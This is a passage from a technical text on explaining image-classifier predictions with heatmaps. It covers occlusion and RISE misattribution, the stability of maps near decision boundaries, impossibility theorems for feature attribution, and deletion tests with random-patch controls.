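Occlusion directly measures the effect of covering a region, but the result depends on whether the software records a logit or a probability. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cat. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 when both are visible, 0.9 when only the dog is visible and 0 when the dog is hidden. Covering the dog gives an occlusion value of +0.5, and covering the cat gives −0.4. If the cat doesn't affect the "dog" logit, the cat's value on a logit map is 0, and its negative value on the probability map comes entirely from softmax.

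As with the gradient of a probability, the size of this effect depends on the margin. In a two-class model, if a patch adds 1 to the rival's logit, covering it raises the margin by 1. If the margin was 0.1, the probability of the top class rises from 0.525 to 0.75. If it was 4, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. The patch is therefore about 20 times as strong on the probability map when the margin is 0.1, while a map of the margin shows −1 in both cases.

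RISE can also give credit to regions that contain no evidence. The value of a region $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_c(x\odot M_n)\,M_{n,i}$$

where $N$ is the number of random masks and $p$ is the chance that a region stays visible. $M_{n,i}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves region $i$ visible and 0 if it hides it, and $x\odot M_n$ is the masked image. With many masks, the formula gives the average probability of the class when region $i$ is visible. An empty region that happens to be visible together with the dog shares in the dog's probability. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution.

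If the image with the dog and the cat also has an empty region, the probabilities above give these values for "dog":

| Share visible | Dog | Empty region | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The empty region always gets a higher value than the cat, because the cat lowers the dog's probability whenever the two appear together. When 90% of the image is visible, all three regions have similar values, but stretching these values to the full colour range makes the dog fully bright, the cat completely dark and the empty region 40% bright. Sakowicz found the same pattern in a test image with a dog, a cat and a region without relevant features.

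Sakowicz expects misattribution to decrease with more masks. More masks reduce random variation, but the values in the table are exact averages, so the empty region would keep its value however many masks were used. Subtracting the average probability over all the masks, which is 0.35 with half the image visible, changes the values to +0.35 for the dog, 0 for the empty region and −0.10 for the cat.

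A dark area on a RISE map can also contain features that the network needs. In one of Sakowicz's examples, the map for a picture of a bull mastiff had a dark patch over the dog's eyes and snout when the masks left most of the image visible. The network also associated these features with pugs and Shih-Tzus, so showing them raised the probability of those breeds. But Sakowicz's tests suggested that the network needed the eyes and snout to recognise a bull mastiff confidently. The dark patch was absent when the masks hid more of the image, and Sakowicz recommends leaving between 20% and 50% visible.

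## Checking whether the heatmap is stable

A heatmap is stable if it stays nearly the same when the image, the method's settings or the model's training run changes slightly. Near a decision boundary, a slight change can also flip the predicted label, and software that explains the predicted class then explains a different class's score. So a heatmap may change because the method is unstable, because the model's response really changed, or only because the software switched classes.

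### Why gradients can work well near a boundary

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to the decision boundary at every image. The largest components of this direction, called the boundary's normal, belong to the pixels that matter most for flipping the label. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to resist small disturbances, and they show when something similar holds for a curved boundary.

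Let $g(x)$ be the gradient map of image $x$. Suppose that for every image $z$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, the map changes by no more than a constant $\lambda$ times the distance moved:

$$\|g(z)-g(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|z-x\|$$

If the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within this range, their Proposition 1 states that

$$\|n-g(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x'-x\|$$

where $n$ is the gradient at $x'$, which they take as the boundary's normal. The proof consists of putting $x'$ in place of $z$ in the first inequality. The closer the image is to the boundary, the less its gradient can differ from the normal.

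Closeness here means a small distance in input space, not a small margin. The earlier image has a gradient of length 2 and is about 0.05 from the boundary. If $\lambda$ is 10, the gradient and the normal differ by at most 0.5, so the angle between them is at most about 15 degrees. If $\lambda$ is 100, they can differ by 5, which is more than the gradient's length, so the inequality does not limit the angle.

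The proposition's proof also mistakenly uses the gradient of a single class's score. The normal to the boundary between two classes is the gradient of $S_a-S_b$. If we treat the contributions in the earlier example of two dog breeds as gradients, the gradient of class 1's logit is (4.0, 1.0, 0.3) for the body, ear and muzzle, and the gradient of the margin is (0, 0.8, −0.7). The model is linear, so $\lambda$ is zero and the class gradient is the same at the image and at the boundary, yet it forms an angle of 82 degrees with the true normal. The argument is correct if $g$ is the contrast map.

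### When the gradient describes a boundary that isn't there

A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within a region, every unit stays either on or off, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is constant. If the nearest boundary passes through the image's own region, the gradient of the margin is exactly normal to it. If a unit switches on or off between the image and the boundary, the gradient jumps there, and the heatmap shows the normal to a boundary that would exist only if the image's region extended that far.

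Two pixels are enough to show this. Suppose the margin is

$$m=x_1-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.02)$$

and the image is (0.1, 0). The margin is 0.1 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the second pixel looks irrelevant. Changing only the first pixel, someone would have to lower it by 0.1 to reach the boundary. Changing only the second, they would have to raise it by just 0.053. The nearest boundary point is 0.051 away, and the normal there has the direction (1, −3), which is 72 degrees from the gradient at the image. The gradient jumps by 3 at a distance of only 0.02, so $\lambda$ is at least 150, far too large for the proposition to help.

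Wang and colleagues give indirect evidence that such cases are common. Algorithms that search for small changes to the input that flip the label usually do better if they recompute the gradient at every step than if they take one large step along the first gradient. Recomputing would help little if the first gradient were always normal to the nearest boundary.

### Maps computed from the nearest boundary point

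To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues propose two methods that first search for the nearest boundary point. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at that point instead of at the image. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses the point as its baseline, so the path is short and passes only through nearby regions. Both formulas use the predicted class's logit, but a user could apply them to the margin instead. The contributions from BIG would then add up to roughly the image's margin, as with any neutral baseline.

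Finding the exact nearest boundary point is too slow for large networks, so Wang and colleagues run several attack algorithms and keep the closest image with a different label. On a standard network trained on ImageNet, this search found such an image for 72.1% of the images tested. For the rest, the program uses the last image that the first algorithm tried, which still has the original label. The search should succeed more often on images close to the boundary, but they don't report a separate success rate for those images.

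One experiment compared ordinary gradient maps with boundary-based ones on 1,500 correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The average distance between the two maps was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for a network trained to resist disturbances, even though the second network's boundary was on average nearly five times as far from the photographs. The proposition predicts this for a network whose gradient changes slowly. However, the distance would also be smaller if the robust network's gradients were shorter overall. Comparing the angles between the maps would have ruled out that explanation.

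The second comparison used boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The table shows the share of each map's positive values that fell inside the box.

| Method | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 47% | 60% |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 47% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 55% | 62% |
| BIG | 54% | 74% |

The gradient at the boundary point did no better than the gradient at the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single piece of the boundary captures too little, which is why BIG combines several. BIG has a clear advantage on the robust network, but localisation may be a poor measure when two classes nearly tie. If the classes are two dog breeds, a good heatmap might highlight only an ear, and it would score no higher than one that covers the whole dog. Wang and colleagues also didn't choose any of the images for having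 a small margin.

SmoothGrad, the fourth method in the table, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, which gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. For a network with one layer, Wang and colleagues show that adding more noise brings this map closer to the gradient at the smoothed model's boundary, and a test on 500 photographs with a deep network showed the same trend. SmoothGrad is therefore an alternative when the search takes too long. But the smoothed model has its own boundary, and a borderline image may be on the other side of it. Averaging the margin over the same noisy copies can show whether its sign has changed.

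### When no single map can be both stable and useful

For some classifiers, no method can produce heatmaps that are stable and also show how to change the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for people who want a different decision and can change their input by at most a distance $\delta$. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if moving the input in its direction, by some distance up to $\delta$, produces the decision the person wants. If no change of that size would work, any attribution is acceptable. They call a method robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input.

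Their theorem states that for any reach $\delta$, and for almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The proof constructs one. With a reach of 8 and a single input $x$, the model's score can be:

- −1 when $x$ is between −6 and 6
- rising in a straight line from −1 to +1 as the size of $x$ goes from 6 to 7
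- +1 when $x$ is beyond 7 in either direction

The model accepts inputs whose score is at least zero, so the boundaries are at −6.5 and 6.5. A person at −2 can reach the left boundary, 4.5 away, but not the right one, 8.5 away, so the attribution must be negative. By symmetry, it must be positive at 2. Between −1.5 and 1.5 the person can reach either boundary, so the attribution can have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero gives no direction. A continuous function can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so every attribution method must either be discontinuous or fail to point someone toward a boundary they can reach.

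The full proof places the same profile along a line in a space with any number of dimensions. The conflict also arises for simple models such as $f(x)=x^2$, when someone at or near zero wants a higher score.

The conflict occurs midway between the two boundaries. At 6.4, close to one of them, only a move to the right works, and the attribution can be positive there and at all neighbouring points. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect unstable maps beside a single smooth boundary. It matters for borderline inputs when one class occupies a thin strip between two areas of another. With a reach of 0.05, the same construction puts the boundaries at about −0.04 and 0.04, so every input in the strip is close to both.

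Fokkema and colleagues also show the problem on profile pictures. Their classifier squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is high enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps were blank. By the formula, this happens when the person and the background are equally bright, since lightening or darkening either one would increase the contrast. A version of LIME that treated the person and the background as two patches gave every pixel the same large positive value, and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, gave every pixel the same small negative value. Changing all the pixels equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of the maps shows how to get the picture accepted.

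The paper discusses four ways round the theorem:

- **Simple models.** If the accepted inputs form a convex set, one without dents or holes, each rejected input has a single nearest accepted one. The direction to it varies continuously. Few neural networks meet this condition.
- **Tolerating jumps.** The inputs with more than one nearest accepted point take up no volume, so one could ignore them. But an input close to such a point can have a neighbour with a very different explanation, and many inputs may be that close.
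- **Abstract features.** The explanation can use a feature in which the model is linear. In the profile pictures, this could be the squared contrast itself.
- **Sets of attributions.** The explanation can list every direction that works. In the example above, the set would be "left" at −2, "left or right" at 0 and "right" at 2.

Fokkema and colleagues describe the last two ideas as preliminary. For heatmaps, providing a set would mean showing one map for each nearby way of changing the decision. As the input changes, the reader would then see a second map appear instead of seeing a single map suddenly reverse. If only one map is possible and its purpose is to help people change a decision, Fokkema and colleagues prioritize that purpose over stability.

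### LIME and distant boundaries

A map can be stable because it overlooks what is specific to an input. For inputs that are lists of numbers, LIME draws its altered copies from the range of the whole dataset. It gives closer copies more weight, but Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the distant copies can still dominate the result.

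Their main illustration uses the half-moons dataset, 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used LIME's default settings to explain its predictions at three points in different parts of the plot. LIME's three fitted boundaries had similar slopes, so they would have passed a test of stability alone, but the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. At one of them, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearest part of the real boundary sloped downwards. The lines followed the overall division between the crescents.

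Laugel and colleagues drew new points from a small ball around each input and tested how well the fitted model reproduced the classifier's labels there. For the three points, the fitted model matched the classifier considerably less well in small balls than in large ones.

They then tried two remedies. The first narrows the range over which copies receive much weight. The second draws points from larger and larger spheres around the input to look for the nearest point with a different label, then fits the linear model only to copies around that point. The table shows the average agreement, where 1 is perfect, on the half-moons and four other datasets.

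| Dataset | LIME | Narrower range | Copies around the boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons dataset, narrowing the range was nearly enough. On the other datasets it changed little, and sampling around the boundary helped much more. These results are averages over whole test sets. For an input beside the boundary, the nearest point with another label is almost the same as the input, so sampling around the boundary means drawing all the copies from close to the input.

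The image version of LIME greys out patches instead of drawing from a dataset, so these numbers don't apply to it. It could plausibly have a similar problem, because a copy with half its patches greyed out is far from the original and may be near a different boundary. A quick check is to compare the outputs of the classifier and LIME's linear model on the unaltered image. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.525 and the linear model gives it 0.45, the linear model puts the image on the wrong side of the boundary, and its weights explain the label poorly.

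### Repeating the map for the same pair of classes

The simplest stability check is to recompute the heatmap after a small change. Every repeat should use the same score, $S_a-S_b$, where $a$ is the class the model originally predicted and $b$ is its rival, even if the predicted label flips.

The two dog breeds show why. The contrast map has +0.8 on the ear and −0.7 on the muzzle, for a margin of 0.1. Suppose a little noise changes these values to +0.7 and −0.8. The margin becomes −0.1 and the label flips, but the two maps are almost identical. If the software instead explains the new winner against the old one, the signs reverse, giving −0.7 on the ear and +0.8 on the muzzle. If it also removes negative values, the only bright patch moves from the ear to the muzzle, and the heatmap looks completely unstable even though the noise changed each value by only 0.1.

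How often the label flips depends on the margin, its gradient and the noise. If the noise in each pixel value is independent and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the margin changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is approximately

$$\sigma\,\|\nabla m\|$$

Suppose an input has a margin of 0.1 and the gradient of the margin has length 2. If each repeat adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.05$ to input values on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and about 16% of the repeats will have the other label. With a margin of 4 and the same gradient, almost none will.

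For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of this strength has a total length of about 19, but a change of length 0.05 in the right direction would flip the label. Random noise mostly points in directions that don't affect the margin, so a map that stays stable under it may still change under a much smaller disturbance designed to change it.

It helps to put the repeats with the original label in one group and the flipped ones in another.

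| Maps with the original label | Maps with the other label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to each other | Similar to the original map | The evidence is steady and nearly balanced, and the noise tips it either way |
| Similar to each other | Different from the original map | The model may respond to different evidence across the boundary |
| Different from each other | Any | The map is unstable near this image, whatever the label |

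Grad-CAM maps often have a broad patch near the centre, so even maps of unrelated images can correlate strongly. To judge whether the maps recomputed with noise are similar enough to the original, the user can calculate two baselines: how much the maps of different images resemble each other, and how much the maps of clear predictions vary under the same noise. The recomputed maps should resemble the original much more than maps of unrelated images do. The comparison should use the signed values, before any normalisation.

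### Does training make maps more stable?

Published stability tests often discard repeats that change the predicted label. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) kept only noisy images whose predicted label stayed the same. They compared an ordinary network, one trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors (adversarial training), and one that combined adversarial training with an early layer that blurs the feature maps. They tested 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using only images that all three networks classified correctly.

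Under noise, Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps changed least in the network with blurring and most in the ordinary network. The researchers also measured output-side stability, which relates the change in the map to the change in the logits. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable. The table gives the results for the plain gradient, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
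|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring undid about two thirds of the damage on the clothing images and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports both 4.36 and 4.16 for the network with blurring. The ordinary network's value, 4.25, is between the two, so it is unclear whether blurring fully undid the damage there.

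The two measures may disagree because adversarial training also makes the logits more stable. If training slightly reduces how much noise changes the map but greatly reduces how much it changes the logits, the ratio of map change to logit change rises. For a borderline input, this is a reason to record the change in the margin alongside the change in the map.

Bhusal and colleagues explain stability by curvature, which is how quickly the score's gradient changes. They derive their bounds for a single-layer model, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Every image's gradient map in such a model has the same pattern, $w$, and only its strength and sign can differ. The derivation therefore covers maps that become stronger or weaker, but not the more troubling case of a bright region that moves.

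Training for stability also produces a different classifier. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% for the ordinary network to 70.8% after adversarial training and 66.6% with blurring. An image that was borderline for the original network may be a clear case for the new one, or the new one may misclassify it, so the new network's steadier map doesn't explain the original prediction. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated whether the maps provided enough information. Maps from the blurred network averaged 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.08 for the ordinary network. These ratings don't measure whether the students understood the decisions better.

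### Changing the settings

A user can also keep the image and the model fixed and change only the method. Any difference between the maps then comes from the method. The settings worth changing include:

- the baseline and the number of steps for Integrated Gradients
- the layer for Grad-CAM
- the size and colour of the patch for occlusion
- the random seed, the number of copies and the weighting range for LIME
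- the share of the image that stays visible for RISE

Random variation and deliberate choices need different treatment. If a LIME or RISE map changes with the random seed, more copies or masks should reduce the difference, and the user can keep adding them until the signs in the important regions stop changing. But more computation will not make maps from a black and a white baseline agree, because each baseline compares the input with a different reference. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a white dog and a black dog that a network labelled "Labrador retriever". With Integrated Gradients, which dog appeared to matter depended on whether the baseline was black or white. BIG highlighted the black dog, and a further test on an altered version of the image supported this.

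Near the decision boundary, the sign of a region's value usually matters more than its exact size. If the ear favours class $a$ with every reasonable baseline, a change from +0.8 to +0.6 makes little difference. If it favours class $a$ with some baselines and class $b$ with others, the user should report each sign with the baselines that produced it.

### Comparing retrained models

Networks from different training runs can give a borderline image different labels. Engineers can check whether a heatmap depends on the run by training several copies of the network and recording each one's label, margin and contrast map for the same two classes.

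The first check is whether the copies agree on the label. If ten copies were equally likely to choose either class, at least eight would agree about 11% of the time by chance, and at least nine about 2% of the time. A 9 to 1 split is therefore fair evidence that the training procedure tends to produce one label, while 7 to 3 is not. When the split is nearly even, a heatmap from one copy explains that copy's answer, but about half of the other copies give the opposite answer.

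The same count works for the sign of a single region that the user chose in advance, but it can mislead if the user searches the whole map for agreement. On a 14 by 14 grid with random signs, about four cells would show the same sign in nine or more of ten copies. Averaging the maps can also hide disagreement. A region that scores +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half averages zero, the same as a region that no copy uses.

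When retraining is too expensive, engineers sometimes compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different times during one training run. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for both checkpoints and retrained models but tests it only on checkpoints. Two checkpoints share a starting point and most of their training, so their heatmaps are likely to be more alike than those of separately trained networks.

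### Reducing stability to one number

Sengupta and colleagues propose the Explanation Reliability Index,

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after small changes. A map that never changes scores 1. Different versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, changes to the model and shifts in the data.

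For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the index was 0.9921 under noise and 0.9868 across checkpoints, but 0.8117 when the test involved redundant features. Yet the maps mainly highlighted edges, and deleting pixels in order of importance didn't steadily lower the network's score. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the maps were reliable by their definition but not necessarily faithful.

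A heatmap method can be stable without identifying features that are useful for prediction. In one test, a method that gave every input the same map scored a perfect 1 for stability, but a model using only the method's highest-ranked features could not predict anything. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for stability over time in the same test, though its highest-ranked features supported good predictions.

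The index has other weaknesses for borderline inputs. It averages over all the changes, so it doesn't separate those that flip the label from those that keep it. If a model uses different evidence on each side of a boundary, its maps should differ there, but that difference lowers the score. The index can also depend on the map's units. With ordinary Euclidean distance, a $\Delta$ of 1 gives an index of 0.5, and dividing every value on the maps by 100 raises it to 0.99 without changing their pattern, though the researchers found that three measures of distance, including one that ignores scale, ranked the methods similarly. Their main table, which covers brain recordings, movement data and electricity demand, also gives one average distance as −0.2885, but distances can't be negative. The published values therefore make poor thresholds for judging whether a map is stable enough.

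### Telling an unstable method from a real change in the model

If the heatmap changes when only the image has changed, the model may really be responding differently. The plain gradient has no random settings, so a change in it means the slope of the score has changed. But that slope describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, and the effect of a larger change may be nearly the same as before.

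In the earlier two-pixel model, the gradient of the margin is (1, 0) at (0.1, 0.01) and (1, −3) at (0.1, 0.03). The images are almost identical, yet the second pixel goes from blank to the strongest value on the map. The gradient map is unstable because a unit switches on between the two images. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 has about the same effect in both images, lowering the margin by 0.27 in the first and 0.30 in the second and flipping the label in each.

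If a bright region moves between two versions of an image, a user can apply the same change to both, such as covering the region, and record how much the margin $S_a-S_b$ changes in each. Similar results suggest that only the local slope has changed, in which case an occlusion value summarises the region better than a gradient. If covering an ear lowers the margin by 0.8 in one version and by 0.1 in the other, the model depends on the ear much more in the first. The two maps should then differ, and averaging them would hide the change.

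## Testing a bright region by changing the image

A user can test a bright region by changing it, running the classifier again and comparing the two margins. When the original margin is small, how much the margin changes is more informative than whether the label flips, because covering almost any part of the image may flip the label.

### Deletion, insertion and replacement tests

A deletion test removes regions from the image, starting with the brightest on the heatmap. An insertion test starts with a black or blurred copy of the image and restores the regions in the same order. Both tests record the probability of the originally predicted class after each step and plot it as a curve, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes. If the map is good, the deletion curve should fall early and have a small area under it, while the insertion curve should rise early and have a large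 area under it. A replacement test puts different content in the region, such as a boat in place of a seal.

When two classes are nearly tied, a curve of one class's probability can make the wrong map look better. Suppose the classifier in the dog-breed example also has ten other classes, all with logits of 0. The class map ranks the regions in the order body, ear, muzzle, while the contrast map puts the ear ahead of the body and the muzzle last.

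| Parts removed | Probability, class map order | Margin, class map order | Probability, contrast map order | Margin, contrast map order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.32 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.7 | 0.10 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The class map scores better when the curve shows probability, because removing the body makes both breeds less likely. CASE's smaller confidence drops on VGG may have a similar cause. Removing the ear reverses the order of the two breeds, so the contrast map scores better when the curve shows the margin. A curve used to test an explanation of one class against its rival should therefore show the margin.

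### Why a flipped label is weak evidence

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.1, and covering the bright patch lowers it by 0.8, to −0.7. The label flips, which seems to confirm the heatmap. But patches of the same size in random places lower the margin by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these drops follow a normal distribution, the share of random patches that also flip the label is

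$$P(d>0.1)=P\Big(Z>\frac{0.1-0.15}{0.2}\Big)=P(Z>-0.25)\approx 0.60$$

where $d$ is the drop and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Even if covering an important patch always flipped the label, a flip would be only about 1.7 times as likely for an important patch as for a random one.

The size of the drop is more informative, because it is $(0.8-0.15)/0.2=3.25$ standard deviations above the random mean, and fewer than one random patch in 1,000 would lower the margin that much. The next table keeps these drops the same and changes only the original margin.

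| Original margin | Random patches that flip the label | Bright patch flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | yes |
| 0.3 | 23% | yes |
| 0.5 | 4% | yes |
| 1 | almost none | no |

The patch has the same effect on the margin in every row, but a label flip is strong evidence only when the margin is about 0.5. At a margin of 1, a user who looks only at the label would miss the patch's effect.

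Checking only whether the label changes also misses evidence for the rival class. In the dog example, removing the muzzle leaves the label unchanged, although it affects the margin almost as much as removing the ear does.

### A procedure with matched controls

A more reliable test has four steps:

1. Record the logits of the predicted class and its rival, cover the bright region, and record both again. The change in their difference is the change in the margin.
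2. Cover at least 20 random regions of the same size and shape, with the same filling, and compare their effects with that of the bright region.
3. Repeat both steps with other fillings, such as a blur, the image's average colour and colours interpolated from the surroundings.
4. Cover the regions that the contrast map marks as evidence for the rival. The margin should rise more than it does for random regions.

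If the bright region has a larger effect than all 20 controls, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. This calculation doesn't require a normal distribution, but it requires that the user chose the region without seeing the results of covering it.

An occlusion map does not meet that condition, because it already shows the effect of covering every patch. Covering the brightest patch again with the same filling would only repeat the original measurement. If a map has 196 positions whose effects are independent and vary only by chance, the probability that at least one is more than 3.25 standard deviations above the mean is about 11%.

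The controls should also come from comparable parts of the image. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested three networks that distinguish malignant from benign lesions on mammograms. Jaheen filled in each lesion and a 5 mm border from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the calibrated logit fell, then subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Regions in the black background would have been too weak a comparison.

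By this measure, the networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts than in other breasts, by 0.34 logits on average. An exploratory adjustment for other differences, such as lesion type, reduced this gap to 0.24 logits. With five controls per image, averages over 1,276 images can be informative, but five controls are too few to judge a single borderline image.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared 15 heatmap methods with random maps. Their classifier detects AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. They blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the raw logit fell. A method passed if the 95% interval for its average advantage over a random map was entirely above zero. Twelve methods passed on 200 real photographs with AI edits, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images. None of the three Grad-CAM variants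 passed on either set.

An earlier version of the classifier called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no saliency map did better on it than a random map. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to a negative logit that hardly varied. Such a failure may be less likely near the decision boundary, but they didn't group their images by margin.

They also tested two simple maps that ignore the classifier, one marking the centre of the image and one marking its edges. On the fully generated images, blurring the centre had less effect than blurring random regions. A bright patch in the centre therefore doesn't always have an advantage in a deletion test, even though objects are often there.

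### How the filling affects the result

Covering a region removes its content but also adds something new, such as the sharp edges of a black square or a blurred patch that may look unlike anything in the training data. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted randomly chosen pixels, blurred them, or replaced them with the average colour. The labels of their example images changed even when most of the content was still visible. In other examples, covering the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest produced unrelated labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

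Each way of filling the patch needs its own controls on random patches. Suppose a blur lowers the margin by 0.8 on the bright patch and by an average of 0.15 on random patches, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A black square lowers it by 1.4 on the bright patch and by an average of 0.9 on random patches, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The black square has the larger effect on the bright patch, but that effect is only 1 standard deviation above its random mean, compared with 3.25 for the blur.

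The choice of filling can reverse a comparison between heatmap methods. Kuturin and colleagues found that, with their earlier classifier, switching from a blur to the average colour changed whether maps based on connected regions did better. They didn't repeat this check on the final classifier, where they used only blurring. That choice may favour occlusion, because their version of occlusion also works by blurring.

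Another way to allow for the damage is to remove the same amount of the image in two different orders. Jaheen replaced between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, starting once with the brightest pixels on the map and once with the darkest. Removing the brightest first lowered the calibrated logit more in 94% to 99% of images. This comparison cancels some of the general damage, but a map only has to do better than its own reverse to pass.

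### What the impossibility theorems cover

These tests are needed because the values on a heatmap don't always show how the prediction would respond to a change in the image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the values can fail to show this when the method is both complete and linear.

Completeness is the property introduced with Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline's score can be an average over many inputs. The linearity condition applies to models that sum a separate function of each feature. It requires each feature to get the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

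The theorems concern a user who sees only a feature's value on the map and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. For example, brightening a pixel slightly might raise the margin or lower it. The user's sensitivity is the probability of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and the specificity is the same probability for the other. Both refer to the model on which the user's rule does worst. The main theorem states that

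$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the sum is 1. No rule based on the map alone can guarantee a higher sum.

For example, suppose the margin $m$ depends on only one pixel, which has a value of 0.5 in the actual image and 0 in the black baseline. Completeness then requires the pixel's value on the map to be $m(0.5)-m(0)$. The table shows three models, each with a margin of 0.1 at the actual image.

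| Model | Slope of the margin near 0.5 | Margin of the black baseline | Value on the map | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −2 | +2.1 | Darken the pixel by 0.01 |
| B | −10 | −2 | +2.1 | Brighten the pixel by 0.01 |
| C | +10 | +3 | −2.9 | Darken the pixel by 0.01 |

The map compares the image with the baseline, and that comparison doesn't determine how the model behaves near the image. Models A and B have the same map but need opposite changes, and models A and C have maps with opposite signs even though they behave identically near the image. A neutral baseline doesn't fix this, because if the black image had a margin of 0 in models A and B, both would have a value of +0.1.

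The proof requires a model class that includes piecewise linear functions like these, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. Under these conditions the result holds at every input, whereas the recourse and robustness theorem establishes a conflict only at certain inputs.

This worst-case result doesn't show that every trained network produces misleading maps, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten networks on each of three small image datasets. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and used the maps to predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients maps were little better than random guessing.

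The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to random guessing on images, though they sometimes did much better on tables of numbers. The experiment is weaker evidence about larger regions because it changed only one pixel at a time, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

The theorems leave several uses of heatmaps open:

- For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient does show whether the output responds. It distinguishes model A from model B immediately, since one slope is positive and the other negative.
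- For linear models, complete and linear methods describe the effect of a change correctly.
- Someone who knows more about the model, for example that its output can only rise with a certain feature, may be able to infer more from the map.
- Grad-CAM and occlusion are generally not complete, so the theorems say nothing about them either way.
- Boundary-based Integrated Gradients can have a baseline so close to a borderline image that it falls inside the range in question, where the proof doesn't apply.

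A map can also suggest which region to test, with the evidence coming from the test itself. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model repeatedly can answer questions that its map can't. Suppose the output changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature moves by up to $\delta$. Their test runs the model at $n$ random points in that range. It never reports a change when there is none, and it detects a real one with probability

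$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that if ten pixels can change independently, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, because it has to search many more combinations. But measuring the effect of one specified change, such as blurring a particular patch, takes only one extra run, plus the controls.

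### Several regions that are each sufficient

A deletion test can miss an important region if another part of the image provides the same evidence, as the two eyes did for the earlier face classifier.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such duplicate evidence in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the class's original probability when the rest of the image is black, but fall below 90% if any patch is removed. They started with the patches a heatmap ranked highest, added one patch at a time and kept the 15 most promising combinations at each step.

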